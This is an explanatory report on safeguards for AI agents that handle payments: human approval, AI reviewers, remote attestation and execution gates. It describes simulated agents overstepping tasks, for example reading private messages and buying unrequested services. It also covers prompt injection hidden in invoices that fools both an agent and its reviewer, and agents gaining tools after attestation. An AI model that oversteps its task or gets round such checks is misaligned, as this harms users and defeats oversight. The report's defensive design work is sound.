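Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Some approvals may have been deliberate, though, as 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight,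 which many travellers would welcome.

Approval fatigue makes matters worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even if their mistakes were independent, two testers with the average refusal rate would both approve about 75% of such commands.

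The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an AI reviewer that replaces most of these requests. But Anthropic's usage data show a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People seem to read requests more carefully when they are less frequent and concern something that matters.

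Fatigue can also build up over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code from the agents could explain part of this. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, users had switched to automatic approval.

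People who turn off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Anthropic's agent both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. Supervising by interruption works for programming, where much of the work is reversible, but not for payments that the bank cannot recall.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so the software should not treat it as permission to stop asking. The Financial Stability Board has a similar concern about rubber-stamping in finance.

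### What makes approvers independent?

Two approvers are independent to the extent that what fools or pressures one does not affect the other. Using separate sources of information probably matters most for independence. If both managers read the account number from the same forged invoice, the second adds almost nothing. The bank could have the second manager look up the supplier's number in its own records, or phone the supplier on a number it already holds. It could also hide the first manager's decision until the second has decided, which would avoid the priming that Westbrook and colleagues saw on the wards.

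Approvers who work for the same employer can face the same pressure from a boss or a deadline. An approver from another department is less exposed to this pressure, and one from an outside firm even less so, but outsiders know less about the business and may need access to confidential data. Incentives can undermine any of these arrangements. If the bank blames approvers for late payments but never for bad approvals, both will tend to approve. A junior employee may also hesitate to contradict a senior one, so it helps if neither approver reports to the other.

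A newer problem is that approvers may rely on the same tools. Two managers who read the same AI-written summary can both miss whatever it leaves out. *Who Approved This?* (2026) documents an engineer at a financial technology start-up whose AI agents read each code change, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer checked the findings and decided whether to post the review, but the platform recorded only that the engineer had approved. It also recorded two conditional approvals as ordinary ones, and both changes went through with their conditions unmet.

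A bank can measure how independent its approvers are by planting harmless test orders that they ought to refuse. Suppose it plants 200 over a year and each approver misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, about two orders would get past both people, while the beta-factor model with a 30% shared part predicts seven. The test would also show which approvers have stopped reading the orders.

### Emergencies

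Waiting for signatures can itself cause harm. If each approver answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, two specific approvers will both answer in time in 81% of cases, but at least two out of three will do so in 97%. This assumes their absences are unrelated, but a public holiday or network failure would affect all three.

In most emergencies, one person should be able to stop an agent, but restarting it should require two. Stopping a payment run by mistake delays it by a few hours, which is better than letting a bad run continue and possibly losing the money. The rule needs exceptions where stopping is permanent or dangerous, as it is in some industrial processes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists permanently blocking a bank account as an action that needs approval.

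Some organisations will want an override that lets one person take urgent actions alone. Attackers will look for it because it bypasses the two-person rule. The organisation can limit the damage by restricting the override to a list of permitted actions, capping their value, alerting a second person immediately and reviewing every use the next day.

### Can an AI system be the second party?

Accuracy is a strong argument for AI reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, its AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and the AI reviewer did not get worse as sessions went on. The experiment included only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe ones the AI reviewer would have blocked.

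The same figures give a rare direct measurement of how much two checkers achieve together. Of the 1,053 commands, only the AI reviewer blocked 800, only the testers blocked six, both blocked 137, and neither blocked 110. The AI reviewer therefore missed 116 in total. Adding a tester to the AI reviewer reduced the share of commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%, whereas adding the AI reviewer to a tester reduced it from 86% to 10.4%. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, so their mistakes overlapped slightly more than chance would predict.

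Two AI systems' errors may overlap much more than two people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell in perfect step, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models and between models that shared a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. Forecasts and test questions differ from payment orders, but these results are a reason not to check an agent with another model from the same developer.

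An attacker can also target both the agent and the AI reviewer. Text hidden in an invoice might cause the agent to prepare a payment and the reviewer to approve it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%, which is still a high rate if an attacker can keep trying.

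An employee who can change the reviewer's settings effectively controls its vote, and if he is also an approver, he has two votes. In any case, NIST's definition of dual authorisation requires two persons.

The best arrangement lets an AI reviewer refuse an action but does not count its approval towards the required number. The 5-million-euro payment would still need approval from two managers, and the reviewer could hold the order even if both agreed. Because the reviewer will sometimes be wrong, people need a way to overrule it, but this should take more than a click. In one of Yan's groups, an AI model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved them 46.1% of the time. The bank could require a written reason for overruling the reviewer and the consent of a third person who had not yet approved the order.

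## How does a computer prove what software it is running?

Remote attestation lets the bank check, before it pays 5 million euros, that the payment agent is the version its security staff tested. Birkholz and colleagues describe several orders in which the messages can travel. In one that suits a single large payment, the payment system starts the exchange:

1. The payment system asks the verifier for a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict, and passes it to the machine on which the agent runs.
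2. The machine already holds measurements of the software it loaded. A protected part of the hardware signs these measurements together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves it. The signed package is the evidence.
3. The machine sends the evidence to the payment system, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it issued, that the signature leads back to a chip maker it trusts, and that the measurements match its reference values.
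5. The verifier returns a signed result. The payment system applies its own rules to this result and accepts or refuses the order.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after the way an employer asks an applicant's former employer to confirm the applicant's claims. In the passport arrangement described earlier, the machine fetches a result from the verifier and can show it to several relying parties. This saves work, but each relying party must check that the result is not too old. If every order needs a background check, payments stop when the verifier is offline, because a relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until it receives a positive result.

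### Why the random number has to be new

Suppose an intruder copies the evidence that the agent's machine produced on Monday, when its software was genuine, and installs an altered agent on Tuesday. Measurements of the altered agent would expose the change, so he sends Monday's evidence, which still has a valid signature. The nonce, a new number in each request, prevents this replay attack. Monday's evidence contains Monday's number, which does not match the one in Tuesday's request, and the intruder cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

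The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. A machine that started in January can sign January's measurements with today's nonce. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to ensure that stored values are still valid, and they note that a machine can always change immediately after it signs. The bank therefore has to decide how much delay to accept. It might demand new evidence for each payment above 50,000 euros and accept an hour-old result for smaller ones.

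Instead of using a nonce, the machine can add a signed timestamp, but this requires a clock that the verifier trusts, and many TEEs only have access to a clock outside their protection. Alternatively, a central service can broadcast a new number to all machines at regular intervals, so that verifiers don't have to track a separate nonce for each request, but an attacker who delays these broadcasts can make old evidence look current. High-impact actions should be fairly rare, so the extra messages that nonces require add little overhead.

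### From the chip to the agent

Each program's measurement has to come from code that ran before it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. The operating system can measure an application, such as the payment agent, in the same way.

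Many machines combine these measurements in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. At each step, the hardware calculates

new value = hash(old value, new measurement).

If the register starts at 0, and B, S and A are the measurements of the bootloader, operating system and agent, the final value is hash(hash(hash(0, B), S), A). An altered agent changes that final value. Once running, the altered agent can add more entries to the register, but it cannot restore the value the genuine agent would have produced, because nobody can in practice find an entry that leads to a chosen hash.

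Nothing measures the read-only code at the bottom, so the verifier relies on the manufacturer, which signs a statement about what the hardware does and how well it resists attack. Birkholz and colleagues call this statement an endorsement. The manufacturer usually also certifies the public key that matches the chip's private key. The verifier stores the manufacturer's public key and uses it to check the chain of certificates down to the chip. The procedure depends on the factory's security, because anyone who copied a chip's private key there could sign false measurements for any software.

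An endorsement often covers every device of a given type, so it can show that the evidence came from a genuine chip without showing that the chip is in the bank's own data centre. To accept orders only from its own machines, the bank has to register their individual keys.

### Where the expected values come from

The verifier needs reference values for every layer, and these may come from several organisations. Birkholz and colleagues name manufacturers as the typical source, and an October 2024 draft in the index *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* adds distributors and device owners. For the payment agent, the chip maker might supply the values for the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), and the agent's supplier might supply those for the agent. The bank would supply the value for the file that sets its payment limits.

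A match with the supplier's value shows only that the machine is running what the supplier shipped. Suppose an intruder adds a hidden function while the supplier is turning its source code, the text programmers write, into a finished program. The supplier then calculates the reference value from the altered program, so the measurement will match. The bank's engineers can read the source code and find nothing wrong.

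Reproducible builds make this kind of tampering detectable. Two people who build a program from the same source code often get slightly different files, for example because the build tool records the time or uses a newer version of some component. Any such difference changes the hash. In a reproducible build, the developers fix these details so that the same source code always produces the same file. Anyone can then build the program, calculate its hash and compare it with the supplier's. If the supplier's program contained a hidden function that was missing from the source code, the hashes would differ.

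*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes using this kind of independent calculation to let an agent's operator prove that a safety filter processed a request. The filter's code is open, so a user can calculate the expected hash instead of trusting the operator's figure.

A program whose code is secret is harder to check. *Trust & Threat Model*, a document on protected AI systems from the chip maker NVIDIA, allows companies to agree on signed files and measured builds without reading all of each other's code. It suggests that they may still want a source review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build for deployments that need high assurance. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could rebuild the program and sign the resulting hash.

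Reproducible builds help much less with a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Outsiders rarely have the data or money to repeat the training. A hash of the weights can show that the model in use is the same file somebody tested, but it does not reveal how the developer trained it.

Reference values also need maintenance, because every security update changes the hash. A verifier can accept several values at once, which gives the bank time to update its machines one by one. If nobody then removes the old value, an intruder can run the old version, with its known flaw, and still pass. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the list of reference values is. Anyone who can edit the list can also make any program pass by adding its hash.

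### Releasing the key to the model

In a rented data centre, the bank has to protect software on two kinds of processor. The agent's ordinary program runs on a central processor (CPU), and the language model runs mainly on a graphics processor (GPU), which can do many calculations at once.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are CPU technologies that protect an entire virtual machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares them with Intel's older SGX, which protects only selected parts of an application. The bank can move an existing agent into a protected virtual machine without rewriting it, but it has to trust more software than with SGX, including a whole operating system.

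The CPU's protection does not extend to the GPU's memory. Some NVIDIA GPUs, including the H100 and the newer Blackwell models, have a confidential mode that protects this memory and encrypts the connection to the CPU. The GPU also produces its own attestation report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a set-up in which the relying party needs both this report and signed evidence about the virtual machine. If the relying party checked only the CPU, a genuine virtual machine could still pass customers' data to an unprotected GPU.

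Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several separately attested parts a composite device. Their example is a large network router with many plug-in units, where one unit collects evidence from the others and sends it all to the verifier. The protected virtual machine can do the same for its GPUs.

The model's owner can also make the model unusable on a machine that fails the check. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until attestation succeeds:

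1. The virtual machine starts without the key to the weights.
2. A program inside it collects the evidence and contacts a key service outside the machine.
3. The key service releases the key only if the evidence meets the agreed conditions.
4. The virtual machine receives the key in its protected memory and decrypts the weights there.

In this design, the administrator has no usable model until attestation succeeds. If attestation produced only a warning, a busy administrator could ignore it and run the model anyway.

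This design is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model. In NVIDIA's division of responsibilities, the model's owner defines which measurements qualify, and a separate authority holds the reference values and releases the key. The owner may not care whether the machine has loaded the bank's current payment limits. If the bank cares, it needs its own check or a say in the conditions for releasing the key. It could also protect its own secrets this way, for example by withholding the agent's login to the payment system until the machine passes the check.

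### What the measurement covers

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model from that of an agent and of a running program. A hash of the weights identifies the model. An agent also has a system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives the model) and tools (other programs it can use), so two agents with identical weights can behave very differently. Common systems for identifying running programs do not identify the agent either, because such a system, in the paper's words, "authenticates the container and not the content".

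For the payment agent, the bank could ask for measurements of six parts:

| Part | How it can enter the evidence | Example of a change that would alter the hash |
|---|---|---|
| System image | The hardware measures it at the start | Someone adds a program for remote access |
| Code that runs the model | It is part of the system image, or an earlier layer measures it | Someone adds code that edits the model's answers |
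| Weights | Measured software hashes the file when loading it | Someone substitutes a retrained model |
| System prompt | Measured software hashes the text | Someone deletes the rule against changing account numbers |
| Tool list | Measured software hashes the list and the tools' code | Someone adds a tool that can send e-mail |
| Policy file | Measured software hashes the file | Someone raises the limit for payments without approval |

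The hardware measurement typically covers the code and configuration present at startup. Weights are often too large to include in the system image, so the machine loads them later. A program inside the protected environment then has to hash them and add the result to the evidence. The verifier can rely on this hash only if it has also checked the program that calculated it.

The bank could put the smaller files, such as the prompt and the policy, in the system image or have them hashed separately. With one hash for everything, changing a payment limit would require a new reference value for the whole system. With separate hashes, the bank can approve a new limit without approving a new agent, and can see which part changed when a check fails.

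Proposals for AI agents differ in which parts they check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt just before the agent runs. But it exists only as a simulation, and it does not measure the agent's compiled program or the computer it runs on. Its checks are also unsigned comparisons within the same program, so they lack the hardware protection that remote attestation depends on.

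*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which the verifier flagged the evidence when the recorded value for the model changed. The experiment used a stand-in value instead of the hash of a real model file, and it did not use a real security chip, so it supports the logic of the check but does not show that a complete system works.

Tools are easy to miss because an agent can gain new ones while it is running. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent with valid attestation "can still silently acquire tools". If the payment agent connects to a new e-mail tool at noon, the measurements taken at eight that morning do not change. To prevent this, the bank could fix the list of tools at the start or require a new measurement and check whenever the list changes.

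Measurements also often omit remote services. Forough and colleagues show that databases, storage and outside tools often lie wholly or partly outside the attested environment. The payment agent might run on a fully measured machine but look up account numbers in a supplier database that nobody has measured. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* does not run a new check when a request later passes to other agents. Even complete measurements would leave some questions about the agent's behaviour open, as a later section explains.

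### A worked case: Attestable Audits

Suppose an AI company tells the bank that its model passed an independent safety test. The bank cannot tell whether it is using the model that was tested. The company does not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor does not want to reveal the test questions because the company could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs the test inside a TEE, so the company and the auditor don't have to show each other their files.

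One audit used AWS Nitro Enclaves, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE) from Amazon's cloud business. The enclave starts from a public system image and creates a public key and a matching private key. It attests to the image and the public key, so the company and the auditor can confirm that the private key is inside a genuine enclave with the expected software. The company then encrypts its model for that enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and publishes one overall score.

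The proof, published in a public log, is meant to bind that score to hashes of the exact model, test code and questions, and to the enclave's measurements. Schnabl and colleagues also propose publishing the system image and build scripts so anyone can rebuild the environment and confirm its measurement. However, their pseudocode for the audit step signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the score next to them. A working system would have to sign the score too, because otherwise someone could pair a genuine signature with a false score.

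In another protocol, for everyday use, the company loads the model into a separate enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the audit. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model, question, answer and audit score. If the bank's agent used this service, the bank could keep these records and later show which audited model had produced a faulty payment order.

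The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, compressed to about 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summarizing documents) and ToxicChat (responding to users' messages, including attempts to provoke harmful answers). They compared the enclave with an ordinary CPU set-up that had the same number of cores, and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

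| Result | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of XSum summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10% compared with the ordinary CPU. It cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine with some cores left for the host system. Not using a GPU reduced speed much more. At these speeds, a 500-token answer takes about four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU.

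The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in the table. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the ordinary CPU's cost relative to the GPU's. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

Users of this prototype also have to trust Amazon's hardware. The same audit could run on TEEs from several manufacturers, which would let each user choose which proof to believe. But every additional TEE would receive a copy of the weights and test questions, so a flaw in any of them could leak both.

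### The overhead on a GPU

Later measurements suggest that confidential GPUs lose far less speed than the prototype did. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, tested Nvidia's Blackwell B200 GPUs together with Intel TDX, comparing the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a well-configured system generated text about 1–3% more slowly, but a system with standard software settings was 30–40% slower. Training a model on eight GPUs was about 10–13% slower. A year earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had written that confidential GPUs could not work together on one model, but the eight-GPU training run shows that they now can.

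Most of the avoidable delay comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, the instruction crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid built a small test program that imitates one step of text generation and sends about 181 such instructions. The protection made this step 2.41 times slower. When they recorded the instructions in advance so the GPU could run them as one batch, the step took only 4% longer than without protection.

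Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss on a rented cloud machine with one H100. At a fixed rate of requests, users waited 21.8% longer for the first token from the smaller of two models and 27.8% longer from the larger. Tokens per second fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, respectively. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the speed with protection instead of the speed without it.) Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, was off during the tests, so they did not measure the speed of a fully secured system.

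The two studies used different GPUs, models and software, so the gap between their results may not be due to the hardware. The standard settings that slowed the Blackwell machine may also have affected the H100, but Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point for similar systems. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 the slowdown shrinks as the GPU handles more requests at once and longer inputs. A payment agent that processes one short order at a time might therefore lose more speed than a busy chat service.

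These figures cover only the slowdown while a protected model is running. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed to start the protected machine or carry out the attestation. Even a 28% delay would matter little for a large payment. If the agent normally needs 20 seconds to prepare an order, it would need about 26, and the managers may take several minutes to approve it.

Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. But many companies send requests to a developer's cloud service instead of running a language model themselves. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, such services usually lack a TEE. A bank that uses one can attest its own agent program, but it has to trust the developer about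 which model answers.

The bank could try to check this by sending the same recorded requests to a known copy of the model and comparing the answers. It would need access to such a copy, and the comparison would give only statistical evidence, because the same model can answer the same question in different ways.

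## How can approval and attestation be joined at the moment of action?

Two managers can approve a payment, and a verifier can confirm which software the agent is running, but neither check protects the money if the agent can pay without it. An execution gate prevents this. The agent can freely read invoices, compare prices and draft orders, but it doesn't have the key, password or token needed to send money over the payment network. The gate holds that credential and uses it only when it has all the required evidence.

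A weaker arrangement puts the approval step inside the agent's own software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the harness, the program that turns a language model's output into actions, may include approval checkpoints. An intruder who alters a harness that also holds the payment credential can delete the checkpoint and still pay. If the gate runs on a separate machine with different administrators, an intruder who takes over the agent can only propose payments.

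The gate also has to be the only way to make a payment. If the agent can open the bank's web portal with a saved password, it can pay without going through the gate. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) requires that one component, the effector, hold the only credentials that can make lasting changes, and a leaked credential undermines the design's guarantees. So before a bank relies on a gate, it needs to find and cancel every old key and shared login that can move money out of the account.

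### A payment of 2 million euros

A bank's treasury department manages the bank's own money. In this example, its agent reads an invoice for new servers and proposes paying the supplier 2 million euros. The gate freezes the proposal as a request record (the names, numbers and times are illustrative):

```
Request     PAY-10417
Action      supplier payment
From        treasury account 01
Payee       Supplier A, account ending 4471
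Amount      EUR 2,000,000.00
Invoice     8832, with the hash of the file
Policy      version 17
Submitted   10:02
Deadline    12:00
```

The hash of this record is a91f, shortened from 64 characters.

The gate then checks where the order came from. It passes a nonce from the verifier to the agent's machine, which signs the nonce, its measurements and the order's hash, a91f. Including the hash stops an intruder from preparing an order on another computer and attaching genuine evidence from the agent's machine. This works only if the measured program never signs the hash of an order it did not prepare.

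The verifier returns a positive result, and two managers read the order and sign it. The gate now has three signed records:

| Record | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation result, 10:03 | The verifier | The machine that submitted a91f is running agent version 3.2, and its measurements match the reference values. Valid until 12:00. |
| First approval, 10:20 | The treasury manager | Approves a91f |
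| Second approval, 10:41 | The financial controller | Approves a91f |

Attestation comes first so that the managers don't spend time on an order from an altered agent. By the time the second manager signs, the result is 38 minutes old. This is acceptable because the agent can no longer change the frozen order. But the bank's security staff might have found a flaw in version 3.2 in the meantime, so the gate checks at the end that the version is still approved.

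The policy rule fits in a few lines:

```
h = hash(the order about to be carried out)

if   two different authorised people signed h
and  the attestation result covers h and has not expired
and  the agent's version is still approved
and  the payee's account is on the supplier list
and  the current policy is the version named in the order
and  the deadline has not passed
then issue one permission for h
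else refuse
```

All six conditions hold at 10:42, so the gate issues a single-use permission. It covers only a91f, expires after five minutes and starts in the state "issued". The gate changes the state to "used", sends the payment and writes a log entry:

```
10:42:07    PAY-10417, hash a91f, PAID
Evidence    attestation result, two approvals, policy version 17
Permission  G-552, changed from issued to used
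Network     payment reference 77310
Previous    hash of the log entry before this one
```

If someone later edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An auditor who has the signed records can also reapply the rule and confirm that the payment should have gone through.

### Changing the payee after approval

Suppose an intruder changes the account ending in 4471 to one ending in 9020 just after the second manager signs. The gate hashes the order it is about to carry out and gets c37d. Nobody has signed c37d, so the order has neither of the two required approvals and fails the first condition. It would also fail the second, because the attestation result covers a91f. The gate refuses the order and logs the reason.

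If he instead forges the invoice before the agent reads it, the agent itself submits the wrong account, and every signature covers that account. Only the supplier list or an attentive manager can then stop the payment, and if his account is already on the list, only the manager can.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company in Chengdu, tested a similar case in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. They propose a common set of requirements for gates, which they call an execution-boundary conformance profile. In their example, a treasury may transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital token that tracks the US dollar, to an approved recipient, Alice. The agent proposes sending her 7,500. The policy requires evidence that Alice is on the list of approved recipients, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer. If someone changes the recipient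 to Bob after the decision, the permission no longer matches the transfer, so the gate refuses it.

Their profile also specifies how the gate handles imperfect evidence. Each required item is valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with another item, and only a valid item counts. For example, if one database lists the supplier's account and another shows that the bank has removed it, the gate refuses the payment until someone resolves the conflict.

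Wu and colleagues ran 34 test inputs through their prototype, including malformed orders and bad evidence, and all 34 gave the expected decision and reason. So did 15 checks on altered, expired and reused permissions. During development, the tests had revealed that the program that makes decisions and the one that rechecks them gave different reasons for refusing an order with no target. The tests show that the rules are precise enough for a program to follow. They are weaker evidence of security, because the same team wrote the rules, both programs and the tests.

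### Paying exactly once

The gate also has to prevent one approved order from causing two payments. In Wu and colleagues' profile, a permission starts as issued and can become consumed, expired or revoked, but never issued again. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. They also ran 100 races between using a permission and revoking it, and no action went through after a revocation.

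These tests ran in one program's memory, where a lock can make "mark as used" and "act" a single step. A real payment leaves the bank's computers. If the connection fails just after the gate marks the permission as used, the gate may be unable to determine whether the payment went out. Resending it could pay the supplier twice, but doing nothing could leave the supplier unpaid.

Das (2026) acknowledges in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* that a local check cannot solve this for every request sent over the internet. One remedy he proposes is an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the recipient recognise and ignore a repeated request. The bank could use PAY-10417 as the key if its payment network supports them.

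A strict gate can also refuse sound payments. Wu and colleagues require the policy version and the recorded context, which in their example includes the account balance, to be the same at payment as at the decision. In a busy treasury account, any other payment made in between changes the balance and invalidates the permission. The gate would then have to reassess the payment with current information, but it could reuse the managers' approvals, because those cover the order and not the balance.

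### Evidence from separate authorities

The two managers and the verifier can't confirm everything that matters about the payment. They may not know whether the servers arrived or whether the supplier still owns the account. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes getting such facts from the organisations or departments responsible for them. It calls this institutional attestation, using "attestation" in the broader sense of a signed statement about a fact. Salfeld-Nebgen bases the idea on how society controls doctors, judges and financial officers, who can think as they like but need independent evidence before they take certain actions.

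In his design, the agent works like a courier:

1. The agent tells a central hub which action it wants to take. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent collects a statement from each responsible service. The service signs the fact together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and applies a fixed rule. It refuses unless the rule allows the action.
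4. The hub carries out the action itself or gives the agent a narrow permission for it.

The agent can't forge a statement because it doesn't have the services' signing keys.

One of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples is a software release. The testing system, the code review system and a security scanner each sign a statement. The hub releases the software only if the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers approved, no review comments are unresolved, and the scanner found no critical or high-severity flaws.

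His other example is an agent that prescribes a controlled drug. The statements come from the patient records system, a drug-interaction service and a licence register. The hub requires that the patient is at least 18, that the drug doesn't interact dangerously with the patient's other medicines, and that the prescriber has a valid licence for that class of drug. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the hub also requires a receipt showing that the earlier release of the patient's medical records went through the same kind of check.

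No person has to approve the individual prescription in this example. The three services confirm facts, but none decides whether the patient should have the drug, so the arrangement doesn't meet NIST's definition of dual authorisation. A hospital could add two clinicians' approvals to the list of required statements, and the bank could combine its two approvals with a signed statement from its warehouse that the servers have arrived.

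The example messages contain the identifier but not the drug, dose or software version. A signed "interaction cleared" therefore protects the patient only if the hub fixed those details when it issued the identifier and carries out exactly that action. The treasury design avoids this dependence by having everyone sign the hash of the full order.

Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that a signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true, and that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each pass the checks. He has published proof-of-concept code but reports no test results.

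### Delay and detection

Rhodes and Kang, whose company AlphaBitCore develops their design, measured how much delay a gate adds. Their gateway signs each decision, the effector carries out allowed actions, and a separate recorder signs the history. On one desktop computer, this increased the time for a simple action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds (66%), and for a batch of 50 parallel actions from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds (4%). In the treasury example, the managers took 39 minutes, so an extra 2.7 milliseconds would make no practical difference. The measurements don't include remote attestation or communication between separate machines.

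Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials of each of two simulated attacks on the same prototype. In one, the effector acted without a decision from the gateway. In the other, the attack altered, reordered or deleted entries in the history. A checking program rejected every record affected by an attack and no genuine ones. Rhodes and Kang say the rejections follow directly from how they built the checks, so the figures confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure its security against a skilled attacker.

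The checking program also works from a record of past events. If an action bypassed the gateway, the program can withhold the certificate that would release the next piece of work, but the money may already have gone. To prevent a bypass, the effector must hold the only credentials, and its software must wait for a decision and a receipt from the recorder before it acts.

### Turning legal rules into conditions

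Das applies the gate to the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk. For example, a bank's risk assessment might conclude that a person must approve any transfer above 10,000 euros. The bank would write this rule as a condition that a program can check, and the gate would refuse any larger transfer that lacked approval. The bank has to interpret the law first, because the proposal does not determine whether an AI system is high-risk or whether human oversight is legally sufficient. Das does not claim that using a gate amounts to compliance.

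One example covers biometric identification when the Act requires two people to verify a match. The gate would reject a single verification, two by the same person, or one that refers to a different match. Das adds that the gate must preserve the Act's exceptions.

The proposal would let organisations keep their existing systems. A bank could place the gate in front of its payment software, which would continue to receive ordinary requests. The bank could start with payments alone and later add exports of customer data. Low-risk actions, such as looking up a record, would not go through the gate.

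Sangam Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, submitted the document to the IETF as an individual Internet-Draft on 5 September 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF does not endorse it by publishing it. The draft expires on 9 March 2027, and its status notice says to cite it only as "work in progress". A supplier that claims to follow it is not following an IETF standard. The draft also has less standing than *RFC 9334*, which at least has the approval of the IETF community.

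The draft's sample code demonstrates the basic mechanism with invented customer-service records. It does not implement all the controls the draft describes for the AI Act and lacks production-ready hardware attestation. The code includes a small speed test, but the draft reports no results.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who vouches for what | Must people approve? | Must the runtime be attested? | If the gate fails |
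|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Separate services each sign one fact | Only if the policy requires it | No, but attestation can support a calculation that the agent ran | The hub refuses by default, and outsiders can recheck its decisions later |
| Wu and colleagues | Sources named in the policy supply evidence, and a separate program rechecks the decision | Only if the policy requires it | No, but an attestation result can serve as evidence | The gate refuses if any condition is false or unresolved |
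| Rhodes and Kang | The gateway signs decisions and the recorder signs the history | No | No | The guarantees assume that nobody has compromised the gateway |
| Das | One component checks the conditions and another rechecks the permission just before the action | Only if the policy requires it | Only if the policy requires it | The gate refuses, or holds the action for review |

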